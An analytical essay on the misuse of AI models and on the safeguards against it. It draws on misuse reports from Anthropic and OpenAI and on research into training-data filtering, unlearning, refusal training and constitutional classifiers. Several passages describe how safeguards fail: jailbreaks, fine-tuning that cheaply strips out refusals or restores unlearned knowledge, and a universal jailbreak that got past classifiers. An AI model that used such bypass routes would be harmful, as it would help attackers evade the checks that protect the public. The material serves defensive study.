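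Most of these offenders used the model for programming. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used it to build attack tools, chiefly malware, and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. The median account used the model for 16 different techniques. According to Guru and colleagues, that range might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years earlier. One skill, writing and revising code, covers a large part of it.

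There are two reasons to treat these proportions with some caution. The researchers chose accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which favours busy accounts and probably raises the median. Also, 80% of the offenders used Claude Code, a product for programmers, so they could be expected to ask for programs.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider field, including propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons. The skills in its cases are mostly familiar ones:

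| Skill | Recorded misuse | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | An operator with no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria while the model translated their replies | Answering a foreign customer |
| Drafting | A Kenyan operator ordered political posts in batches of 50, worded to look like spontaneous comment | Writing advertising copy |
| Debugging | A weapons group in Yemen asked why the test of a guided rocket had failed | Finding the fault in a hobby drone |
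| Research | A Russian buyer looked for intermediaries who could supply goods under European export controls | Comparing suppliers |
| Image descriptions | A producer of fake Bengali news ordered at least 1,500, probably for other companies' image generators | Illustrating a children's story |
| Playing a character | A network of dating apps ran more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Writing dialogue for a game |

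The polite note about new bank details in the fraud case would fit in the second row. Anthropic says each of the Russian buyer's requests looked mundane on its own.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes similar cases, in which offenders fitted AI into their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network apparently located in Cambodia used AI to try to work faster and make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Losing access to one model may therefore do little to hinder them if many models have the skill they need.

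Common skills also let offenders move between kinds of harm. One Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's report had broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms and demanded payment for the stolen data. The group also used automated tools to open verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, tricked people into handing over their identity checks, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. A French-speaking affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, harvested passwords and access keys on a large scale while building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

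Surveillance and influence are just as easy to combine. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria also planned to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad using mass complaints and automated accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who used or tried to use two American companies' models both for an apparent surveillance operation and to generate anti-American material. The Kenyan operator moved furthest from crime, using the same template word for word to promote retail brands.

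These cases usually combine two kinds of harm, but none of them proves that AI made the combination possible. Criminals diversified long before language models existed, and a group may have members with different skills. In the Syrian case, however, the model did supply a skill the operator lacked, because he or she could not have held those conversations in Arabic without help. The operators in the influence cases could produce text easily with a model, but they still had to find an audience. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response, and the campaigns with the widest reach were those that state media broadcast.

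Selection bias affects all of these reports. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A company can describe only the offenders it catches, and someone who asks for one polite email may show no sign of misuse. Only one of Anthropic's cases, which involved distillation, used its most capable models, so the cases are a poor guide to what offenders would do with those models. Outside evidence supports some of the cases. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described the hotel-network attacks that Anthropic links to a Russian espionage group. Overall, the reports are good evidence that these kinds of misuse occur but weak evidence of how common each one is.

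### Common skill and rare knowledge

Fraud, propaganda and most recorded hacking rely on common skills, which any good general-purpose model has because ordinary users need them. Some dangerous abilities also require rare knowledge, which few documents contain and few people have. The usual example is making a pathogen more dangerous. Like any research, it takes reading, planning and data analysis, but it also requires specialised facts and practical laboratory experience.

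Two of Anthropic's biology cases suggest that a stronger model contributes more of the specialised content itself. In the first, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The models helped with data analysis, ideas for studies and some study design, which Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical help. The researcher already had the expertise and probably the virus samples. In the second case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had the stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. A grant application is still far from a laboratory result, and Anthropic does not assert that either user meant harm.

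Suppose that a task requires both common skill and rare knowledge, and that a model's chances of having each are independent, so its chance of success is their product. Suppose also that its chance of having enough skill rises from 27% to 73%, as in the earlier example. If the model has only a 5% chance of supplying the knowledge, its chance of success rises from about 1.3% to 3.7%. If it has a 90% chance of supplying the knowledge, its chance of success rises from 24% to 66%. Keeping rare knowledge out of a model can therefore hold back a dangerous ability even as general skill improves, but this does not help with the fraudster's email, which requires only common skill.

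The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation. A more skilled model is also better at finding scattered papers, combining them and running specialised software, so its chance of supplying the knowledge will not stay at 5%. The result also depends on the user, because a novice needs the model to provide both the skill and the knowledge, while a trained virologist can provide the knowledge and needs only the common skill.

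## Why a model often cannot tell harmful use from harmless use

A trained virologist and a would-be attacker may send a model the same question about a virus, and the model has no information beyond the question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that because of problems like this one, the main defences against misuse must sit outside the model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

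### The argument from context

Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it. The model cannot observe that use, and a malicious user has good reason to hide it. A rule based on the request alone will therefore let misuse through if it is lenient and block ordinary work if it is strict.

The main example is the phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive ones, tailored to a particular person from public information. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask her to open a file. Only the file is malicious, and the model never receives it. As they put it, "phishing emails are just regular emails", so a model could reliably refuse to write them only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, the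 fraudster's note to the accounts clerk is fraudulent because of who owns the new bank account, which the model cannot determine.

This problem is separate from jailbreaks. Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would write the email, because any rule that blocked the request would also block requests from marketing departments.

The same reasoning applies to propaganda. Even if a model refused every request for false information, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. He would lose little by doing so, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information did 50 times as much as false information to increase vaccine hesitancy.

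Their biology case mixes a claim about context with a claim about how much models help. On context, they argue that most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so only a model that refused all bioengineering requests would be certain not to assist him. On help, they argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. These claims are independent, because a model could help an attacker a great deal and still be unable to recognise him.

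In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge that user's intentions better. But this would violate a basic principle of computer security, that a program should have access only to what its task requires, and it would create a new way for private data to leak. Asking users to explain themselves does not help much. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) points out that current safeguards mostly infer context from the request itself, which the user can fill with invented details. Wybitul proposes getting the context from a source that is harder to fake, such as a verified identity.

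### An exception that turned out not to be one

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no context to refuse to generate it, and they think it is important that models refuse. They also list the output of memorised copyrighted text as an exception.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay listed intimate images made without consent among the exceptions, but they corrected it after a reader objected. Whether such an image is abusive depends on whether the person shown agreed to it, and a model has no access to that information, just as it has no access to the attachment to an email. It can avoid making abusive images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile tradeoff that many developers make, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

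The model lacks the relevant context in both cases, yet blanket refusal is sensible in one and absurd in the other. Whether a model should refuse therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on what context is missing.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thinks they make several important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other safeguards belong in the surrounding system or the place of use. He writes that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful.

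The two sides use the same phrase for different things. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and where. O'Keefe means that changing the model is sometimes a good way to reduce harm. Both can be right, just as a car's safety can depend on both its brakes and the conditions it is driven in. Safety engineers have long assumed that context matters. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather.

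Some readers of AI as Normal Technology made similar objections in the comments. One complained that the essay confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot make it unsafe. Another, who teaches law, noted that societies regulate the safety of aircraft and medicines even though people can misuse both.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor credit work on models with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making misuse harder for casual offenders. So their remaining disagreement with O'Keefe is fairly narrow. They favour defences elsewhere by default, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

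### Weighing a single request

Deciding case by case requires some way to compare the two kinds of mistake. A simple one is to block a request when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the request is malicious, H is the harm if a malicious user gets an answer, and B is the benefit if a legitimate user gets one. The left side is the expected harm of answering, and the right side the expected benefit. The figures below are invented for illustration, with harm and benefit in the same arbitrary units.

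| | Business email | Pathogen protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of malice, p | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm, H | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Benefit, B | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm of answering | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Expected benefit of answering | about 1 | about 10 |
| Better choice | Answer | Block |

The model has equally little information about the user in both cases. Blocking the protocol turns away 9,999 honest users for every attacker, but given these figures it is still the better policy.

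The rule also shows how much context would be needed to change each decision. The break-even value of p is B / (B + H), which is about 1% for the email and one in a million for the protocol. To justify refusing the email, evidence would have to make malice about a hundred times more likely than it was at the start. Evidence changes the odds of malice only to the extent that malicious and honest users differ in how likely they are to produce it. A phishing email is written to read like an honest one, so its wording will not change the odds that much. For the protocol, evidence would have to make malice about a hundred times less likely before answering became the better choice. A user's claim to be a researcher cannot do this, since an attacker would make it too.

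H should include only the harm that the answer adds, because an attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere. This is the idea behind marginal risk. On the illustrative figures, blocking is right if the answer accounts for more than about 1% of the 10 million units of harm. Someone who thinks the biological information is easy to find and the laboratory work is the real obstacle may believe the true share is below 1%, and should then favour answering.

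Nobody knows p or H precisely for real requests, and for a pathogen even the order of magnitude is uncertain. But the two decisions are fairly robust to errors in these estimates. For example, refusing the email request would make sense only if the harm were a hundred times greater. The rule also simplifies the choice, because in practice a model can give a partial answer or leave out the dangerous detail.

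### The trade-off between misuse and use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) set out a more general version of this calculation in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a year before the dispute. They observe that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it by multiplying two ratios.

The Value Ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the uses. This equals the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, times the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use. In the symbols above, the ratio is p / (1 − p) × H / B, and it is greater than 1 exactly when the rule requires blocking.

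The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a safeguard affects misuse than harmless use. For a filter that stops whatever it flags, it is the share of malicious requests flagged divided by the share of harmless requests flagged. (This follows the equation in Anderljung and Hazell; their verbal definition inverts the fraction.) Refusing everyone gives a ratio of 1. A more selective filter has a higher ratio, and it is worth using if the product of the two ratios exceeds 1.

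The Value Ratio for the illustrative email is about 0.01, so a filter would have to be at least a hundred times as likely to flag a malicious email as a harmless one. The tools of 2023 fell far short of this. OpenAI's classifier for detecting AI-written text flagged 26% of it and 9% of human writing, a ratio of about 3. Recognising a writer's intention is probably harder than recognising AI-written text. Anderljung and Hazell also mention that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 refused to produce a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. For the pathogen protocol, by contrast, the Value Ratio is about 100, so even refusing every request meets the threshold.

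Anderljung and Hazell treat phishing much as Narayanan and Kapoor would. They think that phishing is hard to tell from marketing, that a model that refused to write it would noticeably hinder honest users, and that the most effective measures may be those that catch the message when it arrives. For toxins, however, they argue for limiting who can get the outputs, because a chemical attack does severe harm and is hard to defend against once it is under way. In 2021, two researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could be turned to designing poisons, and it proposed over 40,000 molecules within hours. But Anderljung and Hazell think that even for toxins, controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, probably matter more.

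The comparison shows that H, the harm in the rule for single requests, depends on the defences the output will meet later as well as on the request itself. A good email filter lowers the harm of a phishing email, which strengthens the case for letting models write emails freely. There is no comparable filter for a pathogen once it has begun to spread.

### Why single requests are the wrong unit

Someone can often split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, so a safeguard that judges each request separately may let the whole project through. The rule above also judges requests separately, so it has the same weakness.

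Looking at an account's whole history helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose each of a fraudster's requests is only twice as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest user. One such request raises the chance of malice from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000, still far below the 1% at which refusing the email would make sense. Seven of them multiply the odds by 128 and bring the chance to about 1.3%. This calculation treats the seven requests as independent evidence, which probably overstates their combined weight, because an honest accountant who writes one note about bank details may well write several.

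Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is far easier to judge whether an account with hundreds of queries has broken the rules than to judge each query as it arrives. Analysts can use a past attack as evidence of intent, for example by matching a disinformation campaign to the account used to write its posts. But such evidence arrives late, so it is a poor safeguard against a weapon that needs to work only once. The delay is tolerable with fraud and propaganda, where each message does limited harm and an offender usually sends many.

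### What has changed since 2024

The argument still holds for common skills. Models write better emails than they did in 2024, but they have no more information about what is in the attachment. Nor do they have more information about how their news summaries, translations and advertising copy will be used. Many honest people need these skills every day, a single misuse usually does modest harm, and the wording reveals little about the purpose.

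The argument is weaker for rare knowledge with catastrophic uses. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what it would take "to be sure" that a model could not assist bioterrorists, and certainty would require refusing all bioengineering. But no safeguard offers certainty, and a developer can reduce the risk by withholding much less material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pre-training data of Anthropic models. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities. A good deal of dangerous knowledge remained, but the result shows that developers can remove some of it without removing all of biology.

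The 2024 premise that models add little to what is on the internet has also weakened. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) collects developers' statements from that year. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, and OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies presented these decisions as precautions, so they don't prove that anyone got such help. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves now write, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that AI "may lower some information barriers". They maintain that the practical steps, such as procuring materials, are still obstacles for an attacker.

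That second premise still looks sound, but it is a less convincing reason for a model to answer than it is for screening orders for synthetic DNA. On the illustrative figures, an answer that contributed just 2% of the harm would still be worth blocking, and the remaining obstacles would have to be very effective to push that share below 1%. This caution burdens legitimate researchers. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Anthropic describing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as "stricter than ideal".

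Hacking has changed more. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor used a framework they had developed with others and reported that openly released models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws. Two years later, *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) recounted that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The 2024 judgement is therefore no longer a safe guide to the risk the best models add. Mythos Preview does not exactly refute it, because that judgement was about open models and finding flaws, while Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them.

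Kapoor and Narayanan adjust their position accordingly in the 2026 essay, accepting that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still put more weight on strengthening defences, partly because open-weight models are only months behind. They also point out that automated tools anyone could download have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that these tools became core to defence. This is reassuring about the long run, though they acknowledge that earlier transitions of this kind were painful.

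The premise about missing context also needs some revision for hacking. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information about how an attack's steps fit together exists only in the attacker's own software. This is less true when a single model carries out the whole attack, as Mythos Preview sometimes did on the AI Security Institute's simulated network. Such a model can detect that it is breaking into a network, but it still cannot determine whether the owner hired the user to try, as many security professionals are hired to do.

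Requests for hacking help are therefore harder to decide than those for the email or the pathogen protocol. The same search for flaws can help an attacker break in or a maintainer fix them, so both H and B are large. When the two sides of the rule are close, a small error in p can reverse the decision, so reliable information about who is asking is especially valuable.

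## Safeguards built into the model

The main attraction of safeguards in the model itself is that the developer does not need to know who is asking. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot explain it to a virologist or an attacker. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to remove or isolate the knowledge later, or leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse.

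### Filtering the training data

Pre-training datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers rely on automated filters. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes one in detail.

The researchers first had a language model list terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the data without further checks. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the knowledge the researchers wanted to exclude, rather than ordinary biology. The classifier needed more computation per document than the term search, but it read only about 8% of the documents,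 so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training data. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training data. In the last phase of training, which concentrates on high-quality and specialised text, a milder version used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would remove. It removed 5% of the documents in that phase, compared with 9% for the strict filter.

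The researchers tested what the models now lacked with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall, although the researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

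More surprisingly, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. Anyone with a model's weights can do this, and it usually defeats safeguards quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the threat-related documents themselves, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood.

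This is not much in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. The researchers think getting good training material is harder. The WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous documents should be harder to assemble than harmless stand-ins. Someone able to assemble them would already know much of what they contain. Filtering therefore most hinders novices, who stand to gain the most from a model's help.

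Filtering fails when someone puts the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert but trivial with the right research abstract. Given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore recover much of what it lacks, at least where the information is public. The researchers reply that a person who can search for the passage does not need a model to repeat it. That is convincing for single facts, but less so for a strong model that can find forty papers and combine them, which a novice could not do with the same search tool. A host could also make use of this weakness by giving the missing documents only to users it trusts.

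Dropping whole documents is wasteful, because a dangerous passage often sits in an otherwise useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. *DETER* (2026), a later paper on safeguards in pre-training, reports that this removes unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge, and that it tolerates labelling mistakes if the model trains for long enough. Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, which is smaller than those in the earlier study. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they found that filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models. This trend is encouraging, but some of the largest current models have trillions of parameters,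 far more than any model they tested.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has tried filtering at that larger scale, but for hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

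Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, that the company traced the rise to security content scattered through the general data for mid-training, a phase between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

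It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploit development. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice. The flaws are real and recent, in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

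| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 points with them, so the cuts reduced the gain by about a sixth. This somewhat understates their effect, because a model that already solves nearly all the tasks has little room to raise its score. If all the tasks were equally hard, the S-shaped curve from item response theory would put the loss at about 27% of the gain in underlying ability.

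General programming skill probably accounts for most of a model's ability to write exploits. To write one, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with its memory, test a guess and fix whatever fails. Ordinary programming exercises train all of these skills. Filtering out material about attacks removes some facts and some practice but leaves the general skills in place. The biology filter was more effective because little else in the training data teaches the same facts about viruses.

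Another explanation is that Moonshot's filter was too narrow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filter could not affect what K3 had already learned in pre-training. K3 was already good at hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured its score on ExploitBench at 32% and ranked it above GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. The filter may also have missed security information in ordinary programming material, such as bug reports and the patches that followed. The announcement contains no information about the training data, as Maier points out, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the filter was. The test also gives the model the source code and a hint, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering is least effective when the prompt supplies the information the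 model lacks.

This second reading is surely right about the 33% of tasks that K3 could already solve. It less easily explains the rise to 81%, which came from training that Moonshot had tried to strip of security material. Either the filter missed a great deal, or practice at programming produced most of the gain. Both could be partly true, since better programming skill may have let the model use security knowledge left over from K3. Finding out would require pre-training a second model of this size from scratch without security material, and few developers would pay for that.

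Whichever explanation is right, the released model is far from harmless. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in tests on three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Neither completed the hardest network. This is compatible with Moonshot's aim of staying behind the best closed models, but anyone can now download a model at this level. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, an American lab that also releases its weights, treats it as a research question whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence at all. Moonshot's figures suggest that developers can separate hacking ability only to a small extent, at least by filtering this late in training.

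### Removing or isolating knowledge

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a trained model can try to remove it without retraining from scratch, which researchers call unlearning. The developer collects one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to keep, then trains the model to change how it handles the first set but not the second.

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with one of the better methods, circuit breaking, which works on the signals that pass between a model's layers. When the model reads harmless text, the training keeps these signals as they were. When it reads harmful text, the training pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the later layers can no longer use them. The results complement those for filtering:

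| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on threats | Works | Works slightly better |
| The same, rating each answer alone | Reduces the model to chance | Works slightly less well |
| Prompt contains the answer | Fails | Works |
| Fine-tuning on threat-related text | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Unaffected | Fails quickly |
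| Fine-tuning, and prompt contains the answer | Fails | Fails |

Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, though even the combination failed the last test.

When unlearning fails, it is usually because modest retraining restores the knowledge. Most published methods have failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Perhaps more worrying, one study found that training on unrelated text, in this case ordinary encyclopaedia articles, could also restore it. A company that adapted such a model to its own paperwork might therefore bring back the dangerous knowledge without realising it. The knowledge probably returns because unlearning deletes little of it. Earlier research by Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more training can remove the wrapper.

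One remedy is to suppress the knowledge in one model and then train a new model from scratch on the first one's outputs. Those outputs contain little of the suppressed knowledge, so the new model has little chance to learn it. Rathi and Radford note that a model trained this way can match one trained only on harmless data. The evidence comes from models of at most 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. The method also gives up the main advantage of unlearning, which is avoiding retraining.

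Another approach is to control where the model stores dangerous knowledge during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject, steers what the model learns from texts labeled "dangerous" into that part, and deletes it after training. The method addresses a problem with any filter, which lets dangerous text through if it is lenient and discards useful text if it is strict.

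The researchers tested the method by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained models on two filtered sets of data. One left out only the biology articles, and the other also left out those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the same loss of other knowledge, masking removed more biology than either filter. It also seemed to work better in larger models, so it could limit the damage from dangerous texts that nobody had labelled. In principle, a developer could keep a copy of the model from before the deletion and offer it to vetted users without training twice. But biology is a large and clearly marked part of an encyclopaedia, and the boundary between vaccine research and weapons research would be much harder to label.

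Researchers have also tried to make the missing knowledge harder to add later. *DETER* takes the texts that a filter would discard and trains the model against them during pre-training, with the aim that the finished model will need more fine-tuning to learn the subject. It compares this with filtering and with unlearning after training, to find out whether the timing matters. The idea is sensible, because the main weakness of these methods is how easily retraining can restore the knowledge. In an earlier attempt to go beyond filtering, *Deep Ignorance* added deliberately false texts about biological threats to the training data to make the truth harder to learn. It found no convincing benefit, and the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because they made the models more familiar with biology in general.

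### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests without removing its underlying knowledge. It is part of post-training, and Clifford notes that the ratings it uses can come from another AI model as well as from people. Because the method needs no list of forbidden facts, it can cover threats, harassment and openly criminal requests, which require only ordinary language. It also allows finer distinctions than deleting knowledge does. A model can learn to explain how a nerve agent affects the body but decline to explain how to make one, whereas a model without the relevant chemistry may explain either poorly.

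Refusals stop a good deal of casual misuse. According to Clifford, OpenAI reduced rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4, which it released in 2023. But despite six months of safety work, users found a jailbreak within 24 hours of the model's release. These figures are old, and developers have since added other safeguards around their models, such as classifiers. Anyone who has a model's weights can also reverse its refusal training cheaply. In one study from that period, researchers did this to several Llama models for less than $200.

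Even if nobody could bypass a model's refusals, the model would still have very little context for deciding what to refuse. The developer trains the model before it has any users, so the developer has to express its policy through example requests and suitable answers. The model generalises from the wording of these examples to the wording of new requests, and a dishonest user can word a request to hide its purpose. Refusal training therefore works best against people who reveal what they want, either because they are careless or because the request is obviously harmful.

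The evidence suggests that removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data does not reliably prevent that behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two 2025 studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to manipulate than models trained on the unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, meaning tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A propensity requires no precise facts, so removing documents does not prevent it, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours. A developer worried about both knowledge and propensities therefore needs both filtering and safety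 training.

### When the model is the right place

Safeguards in the model work best where the danger depends on rare, identifiable knowledge that few legitimate users need. If the knowledge is common, or follows from common skills, the model will learn it from the data that remains after filtering, as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably did with much of its hacking ability. Filters and unlearning both depend on labels, so they can't target knowledge that nobody can identify. The number of legitimate users matters because deleting knowledge affects everyone. A hospital laboratory gets the same weakened model as an anonymous account, unless the host supplies the missing material separately.

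Methods for making a virus spread more easily between people meet these conditions fairly well, because the literature is small, specialists can recognise it, and most users would never miss it. Toxicology is harder. A filter could easily find the relevant texts, but doctors, firefighters and factory safety officers need much of what they contain, so refusing to give the most dangerous details is probably better than removing the subject. Exploit development draws on skills that every programmer wants, and defenders need the specialised part as much as attackers do. The fraudster's note meets none of the conditions.

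A subject may stop being suitable for filtering as models get better at piecing together rare knowledge from published papers. Filtering is also most useful when done early, before the developer knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. If a dangerous ability appears only after training, the developer can use only unlearning and refusals, which are the easiest to undo, or safeguards outside the weights.

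## Classifiers and monitoring around a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model and every answer from it passes through the host's servers, so the host can check both. The host does not need to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, so it can still offer the full model to users it trusts.

### From a written rule to a blocked request

Building a classifier begins with a document that Anthropic calls a constitution, which states in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For biology, the forbidden list might include methods for making a virus spread more easily, and the permitted list might include how vaccines work or what a blood test result means. The permitted list matters just as much, because a classifier trained only on dangerous biology could learn to flag anything that mentions a virus.

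Few users ask for help with weapons, so developers cannot collect enough real examples. Instead, they use a language model to write large numbers of requests and answers for each rule, and to vary them by translating, rephrasing and imitating known jailbreaks. They then train the classifier to distinguish the forbidden examples from the permitted ones. The classifier scores how likely each text is to be forbidden, and the developers choose the score at which the system acts.

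One classifier checks each request to the model, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier catches innocent-looking requests that lead to dangerous answers, and it can stop an answer before the dangerous part reaches the user. Newer systems may also check the model's activations, the signals that pass between its layers. The model produces these anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation. But activation patterns differ between models (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), so a developer has to train a separate detector for each one.

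The host must separately decide how to respond to a flag. It can refuse to answer, which is the safest choice but leaves an honest user with nothing. It can fall back to a less capable model, which still gives an honest user a fairly good answer and limits an attacker to what that model can provide. If the weaker model is already on sale, this adds almost no risk. Or the host can let the answer through and review the conversation later, which does not interrupt honest users but cannot prevent the first harm.

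### Two generations of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic tested this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) by running 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a Claude model. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

At a success rate of 4.4%, an attacker who makes 16 attempts has a better than even chance of at least one success, if the attempts succeed independently of one another. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got past the classifiers on all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Still, most attempts fail, and each failure leaves a record that the host can use as evidence against the account.

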